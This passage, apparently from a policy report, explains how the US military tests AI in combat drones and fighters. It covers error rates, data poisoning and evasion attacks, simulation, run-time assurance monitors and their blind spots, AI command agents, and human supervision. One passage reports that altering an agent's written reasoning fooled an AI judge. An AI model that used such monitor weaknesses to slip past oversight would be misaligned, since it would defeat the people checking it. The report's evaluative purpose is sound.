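When targets are scarce, even a low error rate can produce many false alerts, as in the earlier tank example. Suppose a drone sees 1,000 objects, of which 10 are real targets. Its software detects 95 per cent of the targets and falsely flags 2 per cent of the other objects. On average it flags 9.5 real targets and 19.8 other objects (2 per cent of 990), so only about 32 per cent of its alerts are real targets.

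The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI, requires test plans to include three measures that show different sides of this result:

- Recall is the share of real targets that the software finds, here 95 per cent.
- Precision is the share of its alerts that are correct, here 32 per cent.
- Accuracy is the share of all its judgements that are correct, here 98 per cent.

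Accuracy is the least useful of the three when targets are rare, because software that never flagged anything would be 99 per cent accurate in this example.

Precision also changes with the mix of objects. On a test set of 500 targets and 500 other objects, the same software would produce 475 correct alerts and 10 false ones, a precision of 98 per cent. A manufacturer could accurately report that figure to a unit that will see 32 per cent in the field. An evaluator should ask how many of the test objects were targets, then recalculate precision for the mix the unit expects. To raise precision in the field from 32 to 90 per cent, the software would have to cut the share of non-targets it falsely flags from 2 per cent to about 0.1 per cent.

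Recall is also uncertain when a trial has few targets. If the software found all ten targets in a trial, its true detection rate could still be as low as 74 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level.

### Choosing which conditions to test

Ten factors such as altitude, cloud, jamming and viewing angle, with three settings each, produce 59,049 combinations. Combinatorial testing chooses runs so that every pair of settings from different factors occurs together at least once, which takes only about 15 runs in this case. The method works well if faults come from one or two conditions at a time, but learned software might fail only when three coincide, such as low sun, sea glare and a partly hidden wing. Testers can instead cover every group of three or four settings, but this takes many more runs.

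Runs chosen in this way are good for finding faults, but they cannot be used in the formula for failure rates because they deliberately include too many unusual conditions. For that, a programme needs a second set of trials, drawn at random according to how often each condition is expected to occur in use. It should also test situations at the limits of what it has approved, such as an enemy fighter crossing the border of the permitted airspace just as the jet is about to fire.

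The manual requires tests of a weapon's survivability and lethality to include attacks an opponent might aim at the AI itself. Examples are data poisoning, which is tampering with the data used for training or testing, and evasion, which is deceiving the finished system, for instance with paint or decoys. An opponent may also query the system to learn how it works.

A test team playing the enemy should be able to change its methods after each run, as a real enemy would. It could also have a copy of the software, since an enemy might recover one from a crashed jet. The number of attempts the team needs to fool the software is then a more useful result than an average failure rate.

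### What simulation can add

A simulator can run thousands of encounters overnight, including some too rare or dangerous to fly, such as an airliner straying into a dogfight. The manual calls for combining live aircraft with people in simulators and with fully simulated forces, so that testers can explore how the weapon fails without endangering anyone.

The results are only as good as the simulator, which testers check against real flights:

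1. Before a flight, the team runs the planned encounter in the simulator and records a prediction, for example that the jet will recognise its target at 40 kilometres, give or take 3.
2. The team flies the encounter several times and measures the real distance.
3. If the jet recognises the target only at 32 kilometres, engineers look for what the simulator has left out, such as haze.
4. They correct the simulator and test it on other flights, because any model can match the data that engineers used to adjust it.

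DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, also says that digital models need live data to validate and update them. Its manual on validating simulations, DoDM 5000.102, took effect on the same day as the one on AI.

Running more simulations cannot make up for what even a well-checked simulator omits. Suppose the jet completes a million simulated encounters without a failure, which puts its simulated failure rate below 3 in a million. Suppose also that 1 per cent of real encounters contain something the simulator omits. The jet might fail in every one of those, so the simulation alone cannot rule out a real failure rate of about 1 in 100. Flights that reveal what is missing can lower that figure. Forty flights may confirm that the simulator gets the average recognition distance right, but they are unlikely to include the rare scenes in which recognition fails altogether.

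### Which US guidance is in force

DoDM 5000.101 took effect on 9 December 2024. The Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, still included it without changes in July 2026. Its most valuable rule lets developers see one test set but requires testers to keep back an independent one, which shares no items with the development data and includes conditions unlike those in training. This stops a supplier from tuning its software to the test. The programme manager must also give testers access to the training data and technical specifications. For the CCA, whose mission software comes from competing companies, the Air Force would need to secure that access in each software contract.

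However, the manual excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. It would therefore not cover an American equivalent of Helsing's Centaur or a targeting assistant built on a large language model. Directive 3000.09 still requires testers to test weapons with such software thoroughly, but they have no procedure for doing so. The manual also sets no sample sizes or pass marks, and it leaves performance targets to each programme's requirements.

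Two Department of Defense guidebooks advise developmental testers. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) dates from February of that year, and a second, completed in September, covers autonomous systems (Department of Defense, 2025). The office responsible for the first acknowledges on its public web page, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI components and that the methods are still emerging.

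The Pentagon's central AI office is supposed to issue guidance on testing AI across the department. In 2024 it published several frameworks that supplement the formal rules for buying and testing weapons. The department renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, and ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that the office's existing programmes will continue.

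The Pentagon's work on responsible AI is in poor shape. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible-AI plan were incomplete as of April 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The council that coordinates this work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, told KJZZ that the responsible-AI tenets come from a memo and lack the status of a department instruction.

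Some references in the rules are out of date. Directive 3000.09 tells programmes to follow the manual for the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, which the armed forces used to set requirements for weapons. A new process replaced that system in January 2026, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*. An evaluator should therefore check which process produced a programme's thresholds.

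The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, studied AI testing for the Air Force in 2023. They recommended that the service designate a senior leader to champion AI testing and that it test AI continuously throughout its life. The recommendations are not binding, but they are a useful standard for judging whether the Air Force is organised to do this testing.

### Gaps in the rules for buying software

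Testers can use only the data and access that a programme has paid for. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined whether the Pentagon's standard route for buying software makes programmes plan for that data and access. They took two imaginary projects through the planning stage and judged at each step whether the rules gave explicit, partial or no support. One project was an AI system that combines images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets. The other was a conventional program that plans fuel-efficient flights, included as a control to separate problems specific to AI from those that affect all software.

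The rules covered cybersecurity and delivery in small stages well. They had weak provisions or none on the quality of training data, tracing a result back to a particular model and dataset, when to retrain, and what to do when performance drifts. A programme must plan to protect its data and secure the rights to it, but no rule sets a standard for how accurately images must be labelled, so software trained on mislabelled images of trucks could still meet the requirements.

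Lugo and Davis propose a special track for AI within the existing route, and would write these items into the documents that every programme already has to produce. This seems sensible, because a busy programme office is more likely to fill in a required section than to search for separate guidance.

Their findings depend on their own reading of the rules as of November 2025, and their list of the main documents omits DoDM 5000.101. That manual requires a data management plan, timely detection of data drift, and criteria for retesting after fielding, so the gap is probably smaller than they suggest for the AI it covers. But the omission also supports their complaint that the rules are scattered, since a programme office could overlook the manual too.

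A newer instruction fills part of the gap in traceability. Since 8 September 2026, it has required software teams that use AI to record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. People must also review AI-written tests. This matters because an AI tool that writes both a jet's software and its tests might make the same mistake in each, and the software could still pass.

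### AI agents that help commanders

AI agents may be the hardest systems to test. These programs pursue a goal over many steps and choose their own tools and sources of information. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, in which agents will scan intelligence and present options to commanders. The Pentagon promised to test it rigorously.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines whether existing methods can fulfil such a promise. It collects 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and identifies eight assumptions behind those practices that AI agents undermine.

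| What testers assume | How an agent can undermine it |
|---|---|
| They can sort behaviour into classes and sample each one | Two similar-looking actions have very different consequences |
| They know the inputs in advance | The agent decides which sources to consult |
| The connected systems are fixed | The agent gains new tools and data feeds after the test |
| Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | A small early difference changes every later step |
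| Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | The agent's memory alters its behaviour while the version number stays the same |
| The objective is fixed | The agent reorders its priorities as events unfold |
| Tests of the parts predict the whole | Agents pass on errors, or produce plans that do not fit together |
| A human operator can control the system | The agent acts faster than the operator can check |

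The first assumption fails in one of their examples. An agent proposes moving an army maintenance unit to another area and, an hour before the main attack begins, moving the unit that shields it. A tester who treats both as "unit reassignments" and checks only one might pick the harmless move and miss the disastrous one.

In one experiment, two AI models each gave unsafe answers less than 3 per cent of the time when attacked alone, but an attacker who combined them got unsafe results 43 per cent of the time. The experiment did not involve a command system, but it is a good reason to test the assembled system as well as each model.

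Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record cannot support a broad claim such as "this system is reliable". They propose ten narrower claims that testers might be able to support. For example, testers could show that an agent works within one defined role, or that a separate program blocks forbidden actions before they take effect. They could also measure how much the agent's results vary between identical runs. Testers would also judge the steps an agent took, because an acceptable final plan can hide an unsafe action.

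Using another AI model to do that judging is risky. Researchers found that changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised the judging model's false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent.

Some uncertainty will remain at the time of fielding. One proposal is to accept it only until a set condition is met, and to name someone responsible for it. For example, a planning agent might be approved only for supply routes, for 60 days or until someone connects it to a new data source, with one officer responsible for deciding what happens next. This is better than an open-ended approval because someone has to review the evidence again.

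Richard and colleagues ran no tests of their own, and many of the methods they recommend have never been tried in a command system. They identify human supervision as the largest gap but do not assess how to close it. They also exclude conventional machine learning, so their findings do not apply directly to the software that recognises targets for a jet. Expiry conditions would suit that software too, because 2,995 encounters with last year's decoys without a failure are weak evidence of how it will handle this year's.

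## Flight testing, from simulation to live weapons

Test teams begin in simulation and work up to live weapons in stages, because the encounters they most need to measure are often too dangerous to try first. The aim is for most faults to appear where they do the least harm. Programmes set their own thresholds, but each stage should produce some minimum evidence before the next one begins.

### The usual build-up

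| Stage | What it adds | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Thousands of encounters with nobody at risk | The software meets its targets and keeps to its safety limits in encounters its developers have not seen |
| Ground tests | The jet's real computers, wiring and delays | The stop order and the backup still work when engineers cut a sensor or the radio link |
| Flight with a safety pilot, or over an empty range | Real air, weather and sensors | The jet flies as the simulator predicted, and the team can explain every takeover |
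| Inert weapons | The weight and release of a missile with no motor or warhead | The missile falls clear, and the jet holds it in every run without permission to fire |
| Live weapons | A missile that flies to a target | The missile hits the right target drone with other aircraft in view |
| Large exercises | Ordinary crews, many aircraft and opponents who adapt | Crews can direct and stop the jets, and errors stay below the limit for fielding |

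Shield AI, one of the CCA's software suppliers, describes in *Autonomy for the World* the standards its dogfighting software had to meet before leaving the simulator. The software had to kill the opponent in more than 90 per cent of offensive matches and die in fewer than 10 per cent of defensive ones. Engineers also checked how smoothly it flew and how accurately it aimed the gun. The company then ran the software on real aircraft hardware before letting it fly.

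Testers still found faults in flight. Pilots noticed that the software closed in too aggressively for a gun shot, so engineers retrained it with a limit on closing speed that depended on range. Shield AI concluded that simulation does not exactly match real flight.

The first flights take place under strict rules. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes the rules for a neural network that would fly as a wingman to another aircraft. A human pilot flies the jet to and from the test range, and the software flies only in between. The weather must be clear, the jet must stay between a minimum and a maximum height, and the team must have run every scenario in simulation. If anything unforeseen happens, the pilots of both aircraft take control and end the test. These rules make the flight safe partly by excluding the clouds and unexpected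 events of combat, so a good result only justifies beginning the next stage.

Testers can also replace the target with a digital one to help find the source of a fault. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, a paper from October 2026, describes a learned controller that failed in its first flights. The team could not tell whether the controller was steering badly outside the simulator or the drone was failing to see its target. They had the drone chase a target that existed only in software, six times with the target standing still and eight times with it moving. The paper reports that the drone could intercept the virtual target, which ruled out the controller as the cause and left perception as the likely problem. A digital target is a good test of steering, but it does not test whether a jet can recognise a real aircraft.

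### How run-time assurance works

Nobody can fully check in advance what learned software will do, so engineers often put a simpler program in charge of safety during flight, an approach called run-time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case from May 2016 in which such a system took over from a human pilot. An F-16 student passed out over Arizona in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

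A run-time assurance system has five parts:

1. The untrusted controller, such as an AI pilot, proposes a command.
2. The monitor reads the aircraft's height, speed and position and predicts what the command would do.
3. The safe region contains every situation from which the backup could still keep the jet within its limits.
4. The trusted backup is a simple manoeuvre that engineers can check thoroughly, such as levelling the wings and pulling up.
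5. The switching rule passes the command on if the jet would still be in the safe region afterwards. Otherwise the backup takes over.

The safe region excludes some states in which the jet is still within its limits. For example, a jet just above its minimum altitude may be diving too fast to pull up before it drops below that altitude.

Suppose the floor is 10,000 feet and the jet is descending at 300 feet per second. The backup takes one second to respond, then reduces the rate of descent by 60 feet per second every second. If v is the rate of descent, t the delay and a the rate at which the backup slows the descent, the jet loses this much height before it levels out:

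v × t + v² / 2a = 300 × 1 + 300² / 120 = 1,050 feet

The backup must therefore take over at or above 11,050 feet. If the backup waited until the jet reached the floor, the jet would sink to 8,950 feet. At twice the rate of descent, the jet would need 3,600 feet instead of 1,050, so a fixed warning height would not work.

The monitor repeats the calculation many times a second. Suppose it checks every tenth of a second and the jet drops 30 feet between checks. At 11,100 feet, the AI's command would take the jet to 11,070, from where the backup could level out at 10,020, so the monitor allows it. At the next check, the command would take the jet to 11,040, from where the backup could level out only at 9,990, so the monitor rejects it and starts the backup at 11,070 feet.

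The monitor and backup appeal to testers mainly because they do not get harder to check as the AI becomes more complex. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers need not repeat those checks when they change the AI. The checks cover only the safety limits, not how well the new version fights.

### A guardrail on a real fighter

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a smoother version in September 2024 on the X-62A, an F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses for experiments. Their system does not switch abruptly. It mixes the two commands:

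actual command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

The backup's share of control, λ, equals e^(−βh), where h is the margin the jet would have left if the backup took over now, and β sets how sharply that share rises as the margin shrinks. With an illustrative β of 0.003 per foot, the backup would have 5 per cent of the control at a margin of 1,000 feet, 74 per cent at 100 feet and all of it at zero.

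Over five flights and 14 test points, a pilot tried to force the jet through a floor at 18,700 feet, a ceiling at 22,700 feet and a side boundary. The system kept the jet within all three limits. The jet did exceed its g limits by fractions of a g, because its controls respond in a more complex way than they did in the model. It also bobbed near the height limits, and the system began to intervene well above the floor.

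A human gave the commands on these flights, so they did not test the guard on an AI's commands. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) had tested a related system with authority over a neural-network pilot, but only in a simulation of the X-62A.

### What run-time assurance cannot catch

Run-time assurance cannot reliably stop a jet from attacking the wrong target. A CCA at 15,000 feet, inside its permitted airspace and cleared to fire, could mistake a friendly jet with broken identification equipment for an enemy and still pass every height, speed and boundary check. To reject the shot, the monitor would need a reliable way to tell friend from enemy, and if engineers had one, they would already have built it into the jet. Arkin's "ethical governor" has the same weakness because its rules depend on the software's identification of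 the target.

Engineers can block any launch that is outside a set area, lacks a pilot's approval, or has a known airliner in the line of fire. These locks reduce the number of possible mistakes, but none of them prevents a launch when the pilot wrongly approves a target inside the area.

The guarantee also depends on an accurate model of the aircraft. Suppose the jet in the example above is heavier than the monitor assumes, and the backup can reduce the descent by only 45 feet per second each second. The jet then needs 1,300 feet to level off and sinks to 9,770, well below the floor, even though the monitor worked as designed. False height or position readings would cause similar trouble.

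A limit can be dangerous in combat. For example, a jet that isn't allowed below 10,000 feet cannot dive below that to escape a missile. If commanders will be able to relax the limits in war, testers need to fly the jet with the relaxed settings too.

### The X-62A and the first AI dogfights

Machine-learning software first flew the X-62A in December 2022. The Air Force Research Laboratory counted 12 flight tests in the first half of that month, all against simulated opponents. Some were dogfights and others engagements beyond visual range. The dogfights were part of Air Combat Evolution, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

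In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks, and finished with nose-to-nose passes in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports 21 test flights in total and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software.

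The tests had several layers of protection. Shield AI's rules required a fight to stop if a jet went below 10,000 feet or came within 1,000 feet of another. A system of "safety trips" from the 1990s monitored more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. When the jet neared one, the system disconnected the AI, steadied the aircraft and gave control to a safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said this kept every flight "low risk", meaning no riskier than ordinary F-16 flying.

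Kohler reports that safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights. He gives no figure for the other flights, or for how often the automatic trips switched it off. TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* reports that engineers reprogrammed the software almost daily, so the flights tested many slightly different programs. Even if all 21 flights had used the same software and none had needed a takeover, they could rule out only a takeover rate above roughly 1 flight in 7.

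The dogfights showed that a test team can fly learned software close to another aircraft without hurting anyone, but they are much weaker evidence about combat. The Pentagon did not tell DefenseScoop who won. The Washington Times (2024) pointed out that an earlier AI had beaten a human pilot 5–0 in a simulator, but nobody had yet trained it to follow the rules that keep pilots safe. Without a result from the real jets, outsiders cannot tell how much of that advantage remained once the AI had to follow those rules.

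The Pentagon also said it had tested whether the AI obeyed "ethical requirements". DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) lists these as combat training rules, weapons engagement zones and clear lines of fire, all of which concern where and when a jet may shoot. The AI never had to work out whom to shoot, because it faced only one opponent, whose identity everyone knew beforehand.

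Other gaps remained in 2025. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) noted that the X-62A flew only air-to-air missions and did not use real-world sensors or face contested conditions or uncooperative opponents. Two later projects partly filled these gaps.

In the first, called Have Remy, AI agents tried to dodge simulated missiles. Lockheed Martin built dozens of agents and moved the best ones up through increasingly realistic simulators. At least five reached the X-62A, which made about six flights in autumn 2025, Aerospace America reported. The crew took back control whenever the agent escaped, was hit or exceeded a safety limit. Once, to go left, an agent banked right and pushed the nose down, lifting the crew out of their seats. This might be a clever way to dodge a missile or an accident of training, but either way a pilot flying alongside would struggle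 to anticipate it.

In the second project, Have Heat, AI agents used live data from an infrared pod to intercept a T-38 training jet 27 times in eight flights in April 2026, according to The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026). This was an advance on simulated targets, but neither that report nor the Air Force's own account gives the number of attempts, so the success rate cannot be calculated. As before, the agents did not have to determine whether the aircraft they were chasing was the target. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes a parallel project that tested stronger rules for keeping autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users, but gives no results.

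Colonel James Valpiani, who commanded the Test Pilot School, said in 2024 that neither civil nor military authorities had a way to certify machine learning for flight-critical systems. The X-62A relied instead on its safety trips and the pilot on board. Without a pilot, the safety of an uncrewed jet depends more on its automatic protections and on keeping people away from the range.

### Centaur on the Gripen E

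Sweden flew Helsing's Centaur software on a Gripen E fighter three times between 28 May and 3 June 2025. Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing’s AI agent Centaur successfully tested on Saab Gripen E fighter* reports that the flights took place over the Baltic Sea under a contract from Sweden's defence procurement agency. Centaur flew the jet through engagements beyond visual range while a safety pilot supervised. The final opponent was a crewed Gripen D.

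Saab also changed the mission conditions and withheld essential data, according to GovConExec's *Saab Tests Helsing’s AI Agent in Gripen E Fighter Jet*. This is good practice because software that does well with complete data may fail badly when jamming removes some of it. But three flights could cover only a few of the possible combinations, and the companies announced success without giving an error rate. Jennings wrote in *Saab, Helsing progress Project Beyond to equip Gripen E with AI* that more tests would follow.

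Accounts differ on Centaur's part in the shooting. According to Saab's press release, reprinted by Joint Forces News as *Saab Achieves AI Milestone with Gripen E* (2025), Centaur cued the pilot to fire. According to Defence Industry Europe, it issued "fire commands". The shots were simulated because the opponent was a crewed jet, and both phrases may describe the same message on a screen. On an armed aircraft the difference would matter a great deal, because a pilot can ignore a cue. Evaluators should trace the signal to find out whether it triggers anything if the pilot does nothing.

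### The CCA test record

General Atomics' YFQ-42A was the first CCA to fly, in August 2025, and Anduril's YFQ-44A followed at the end of October. First flights show that an aircraft can take off, stay under control and land. Later tests cover its mission software and weapons.

On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off near an airport that General Atomics owns in the California desert. The crash destroyed the aircraft but injured nobody. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) reports that a joint review with the Air Force traced the crash to an autopilot error involving the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. Engineers changed the software, technical authorities approved the change, and the company announced the return to flight on 21 May.

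Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* reports that the mission software is separate from the autopilot, so the crash is not evidence about the mission software. It is still a warning about run-time assurance, because a backup manoeuvre relies on the autopilot and on correct figures for the aircraft's weight and balance. A monitor using the same wrong figures would probably not have saved the jet. General Atomics did not say which fuel and weapon loads testers flew to check the fix, which matters because weight and balance change as a jet burns fuel and shift suddenly when it releases a missile.

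In early April, airmen from the Experimental Operations Unit flew the YFQ-44A on several sorties from Edwards Air Force Base. Because the airmen were not engineers or test pilots, this was the closest thing to operational testing so far. The sorties were meant to work out how to deploy and maintain the jets, not to test how well they fight.

In July a YFQ-44A carried out its first live firing, a complete strike on a simulated target beyond the operator's line of sight. This tested whether the jet, its data links and its human operator could complete every step up to and including weapon release. Because the target was simulated, the firing did not test how they would handle a target that evaded, jammed their signals or proved to be an airliner.

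In October an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A drone in flight. Stassis reports in Military Times that a test wing, a test and evaluation squadron and the Experimental Operations Unit were among the participants, and that the Air Force will use the data in further developmental testing. The flight showed that the control link worked between one fighter and one drone, but not whether a pilot can manage several drones while under attack, or what the drone does when jamming cuts the link.

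In November a YFQ-42A fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. The missile came from the jet's internal weapons bay, according to *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026). Launching from a bay is demanding because the missile has to drop clear of the aircraft through disturbed air before it accelerates away. The corrected autopilot also had to adjust to a sudden change in weight. The test again did not include target recognition.

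The next step is Emerald Flag, the CCAs' first large exercise, planned for December. Trevithick (2026), in *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise*, describes it as a new opportunity to see how the drones work with crewed aircraft. According to Aviation Week's *U.S. Air Force Prepares To Put Its CCAs To The Test*, it should also advance the autonomy software. With many friendly aircraft in the same sky, testers could at last record how often the software mistakes one for an enemy. The figure will be usable only if they define a mistake beforehand and log every encounter, including those without mistakes.

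### Risk in testing and risk in war

The Air Force treats the crash as a sign that its approach works. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the purchase of fighters and advanced aircraft, told reporters that the programme accepts "acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk", according to Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight*. He reasons that a fault found over an empty desert destroys a drone, while the same fault in war could lose a battle or kill a pilot. Testing more cautiously would also delay aircraft meant to take risks in place of pilots.

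The crash supports his view, because it injured nobody, the fix took about six weeks, and the other design kept flying in the meantime. If an uncrewed jet never crashes in testing, the tests might have been undemanding.

The production contracts are harder to defend on these grounds. The Air Force announced them on 17 June, less than four weeks after the YFQ-42A returned to flight. The YFQ-44A had not yet fired a live weapon, and the YFQ-42A's missile launch was five months away. Full operational testing cannot begin until the Air Force has chosen the final combat software.

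Buying early is a reasonable risk if later faults are in the software, which engineers can correct across a whole fleet. The risk is harder to justify if operational testing shows that a sensor cannot tell similar aircraft apart at the necessary range, because the Air Force would then have to refit jets it had already paid for or accept the weakness. Officials who have ordered hundreds of aircraft also have a strong reason to interpret disappointing results favorably, and the independent test office can only advise them. The Air Force could limit the problem by making the purchase of each later batch depend on specific test results.

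Helfrich's argument also applies only to risks taken in testing. The programme has risked aircraft and learned from losing one. But in the firings made public so far, no CCA has had the chance to target the wrong aircraft, so the risk of that mistake remains for operations. The programme could test for it without endangering anyone by flying a CCA among friendly jets and target drones, carrying a real missile seeker but unable to launch, and recording which aircraft it would have attacked.

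## Testing whether human supervision and decision aids work

The Air Force relies mainly on a human operator to stop a CCA from firing at the wrong aircraft. Operators also make mistakes, so evaluators have to test the operator and the software together. A record that the operator pressed "approve" doesn't show that they could have caught an error.

### What a real approval requires

Richard and colleagues reviewed research on human supervisors for their study of AI agents. It suggests that an operator needs time, information, an understanding of the system's limits and the authority to step in. Suppose a CCA asks a pilot to approve an attack on an aircraft that its software has labelled hostile:

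- Time: the pilot needs long enough to check the label before the chance to fire passes.
- Information: the pilot needs to see the evidence behind the label, such as the radar track and whether the aircraft answered an identification signal.
- Understanding: the pilot needs to know when the software tends to go wrong, for instance that it confuses two types of jet when it sees them from behind.
- Power to refuse: refusing has to be as easy as approving and must not count against the pilot.

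An operator's power to refuse a target is easy to overlook because it depends more on the organisation than on the interface. If operators can approve with one tap but must type a reason for every refusal, doubtful targets will tend to be approved. Testers can have someone play an impatient commander who presses operators to approve a target that the evidence does not support, then count how many approve it.

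Richard and colleagues report that more automation usually improves routine performance, but leaves people less aware of the situation and worse at recovering when the automation fails. On-screen explanations do not reliably solve these problems, and can make people trust a wrong answer more, especially if they are hard to follow or simply make the answer sound plausible. A programme that adds explanations should therefore test operators with and without them.

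### Turning US policy into measures

The Department of Defense directive requires a weapon's controls to show clearly which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. It also lists human error and faulty human-machine interaction as causes of failure. If a confusing screen leads a pilot to approve an attack on a friendly jet, the weapon system has failed, even if every component worked.

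Testers have to choose their own measures and pass marks for the directive's demands on controls and training.

| What the directive asks for | What to measure | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Informed decisions about targets | Share of wrong recommendations rejected and of correct ones accepted | Hide known errors among ordinary recommendations |
| Controls that show who does what | Share of operators who can say what the system will do next | Freeze the screen in mid-mission and ask |
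| Clear feedback on the system's status | Time to notice a failed sensor or a lost link | Cause the failure without warning |
| Clear procedures for switching functions off | Time from the decision to stop until the system stops | Call off an attack while it is under way |
| Training in the system's limits | How well operators predict its errors | Show them scenes from past tests and ask where it failed |

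The override rate, the share of recommendations that operators reject, is of little use to testers by itself. Suppose operators see 200 recommendations, 20 of them wrong, and reject 15 of the wrong ones and 9 of the 180 correct ones. They override 12 per cent and catch three-quarters of the errors. Operators who rejected 12 per cent at random would have the same override rate but catch only two or three errors. Because the test included only 20 errors, the first group's true detection rate could be anywhere from about 51 to 91 per cent.

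A test with so many errors may also overstate how well operators catch them. People monitor a system less closely as it becomes more reliable, so someone who expects an error in every ten recommendations will probably look harder than someone who expects one in a hundred. At one error in a hundred, it takes 2,000 recommendations to present 20 errors. Hiding occasional errors in routine training exercises over several months would be cheaper than running a dedicated test of that size.

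High approval rates in service are equally hard to interpret, because approvals rise both when the software improves and when approving becomes a habit. Richard and colleagues recommend recording each rejection and the reason for it. Reviewers could then recheck a random sample of approvals to estimate how many errors went through.

The directive doesn't cover decision aids, and Lugo and Davis found that guidance on human oversight of AI software is mostly in supplementary documents, not in the ones programme offices work from. An evaluator judging a decision aid should first check whether anyone has tested its operators.

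### How many drones one person can supervise

Suppose an operator receives 12 requests to engage in 10 minutes and needs an average of 40 seconds to review each one. The reviews take only 8 of the 10 minutes, but requests can still be delayed because several may arrive at once and a difficult one holds up those behind it.

If both arrivals and review times vary randomly, as in the simplest standard model of a queue, the average wait before a review starts is:

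average wait = review time × busy share / (1 − busy share)

The operator is busy for 480 of every 600 seconds, a share of 0.8, so the average wait is 40 × 0.8/0.2 = 160 seconds. With 14 requests, the busy share rises to 0.933 and the average wait to 560 seconds. With 15, the operator is busy the whole time and the backlog keeps growing.

Now suppose each drone sends an average of one request every five minutes.

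| Drones | Requests in 10 minutes | Operator's time taken up | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 40% | 27 seconds |
| 4 | 8 | 53% | 46 seconds |
| 5 | 10 | 67% | 80 seconds |
| 6 | 12 | 80% | 160 seconds |
| 7 | 14 | 93% | 560 seconds |
| 8 | 16 | 107% | Keeps growing |

Adding a seventh drone increases the operator's workload by a sixth but makes requests wait three and a half times as long. Even six drones are probably too many for air combat, because a fighter flying at 300 metres per second covers 48 kilometres during the 160-second wait. The situation will have changed by the time the operator looks at the request. If most requests must start review within a minute, three drones are a more realistic limit, though about 16 per cent of requests would still wait longer.

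These are long-run averages, so a single ten-minute burst starting with no backlog would have shorter waits. But drones that spot the same enemy formation will all send requests at once, which makes waits longer. A pilot who is also flying a fighter will need more than 40 seconds for some reviews. Testers should therefore measure the limit with real crews, adding drones until performance drops, rather than accept a figure for how many drones one person can steer.

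Adding a second operator who shares the queue would cut the average wait for 12 requests from 160 seconds to about 8. A single operator could cut it to 13 seconds by checking less carefully and spending 20 seconds on each review instead of 40. A commander watching only response times would see that as a great improvement. Testers therefore have to record how many wrong recommendations operators catch as the load rises, because overload may lead to careless approvals long before it causes delays.

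### Automation bias in accidents and experiments

The best-known military example of automation bias, or relying too much on a machine, comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in separate incidents, killing three airmen. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a chain of human and machine failures in which the Patriot's automated tracking and identification systems made errors and established practice was to default to the automated settings. Testing the software alone could have found the identification errors, but only a test with crews following their normal procedures would have shown that the errors were likely to go uncorrected.

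People can also trust a machine too little, which is called algorithm aversion. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification in favor of their own wrong judgment. Testers therefore have to count the correct recommendations that operators reject as well as the wrong ones they accept.

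Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 directive, and Lauren Kahn tested both tendencies on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds they judged ten more aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds they then received advice from a supposed human analyst or AI algorithm, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

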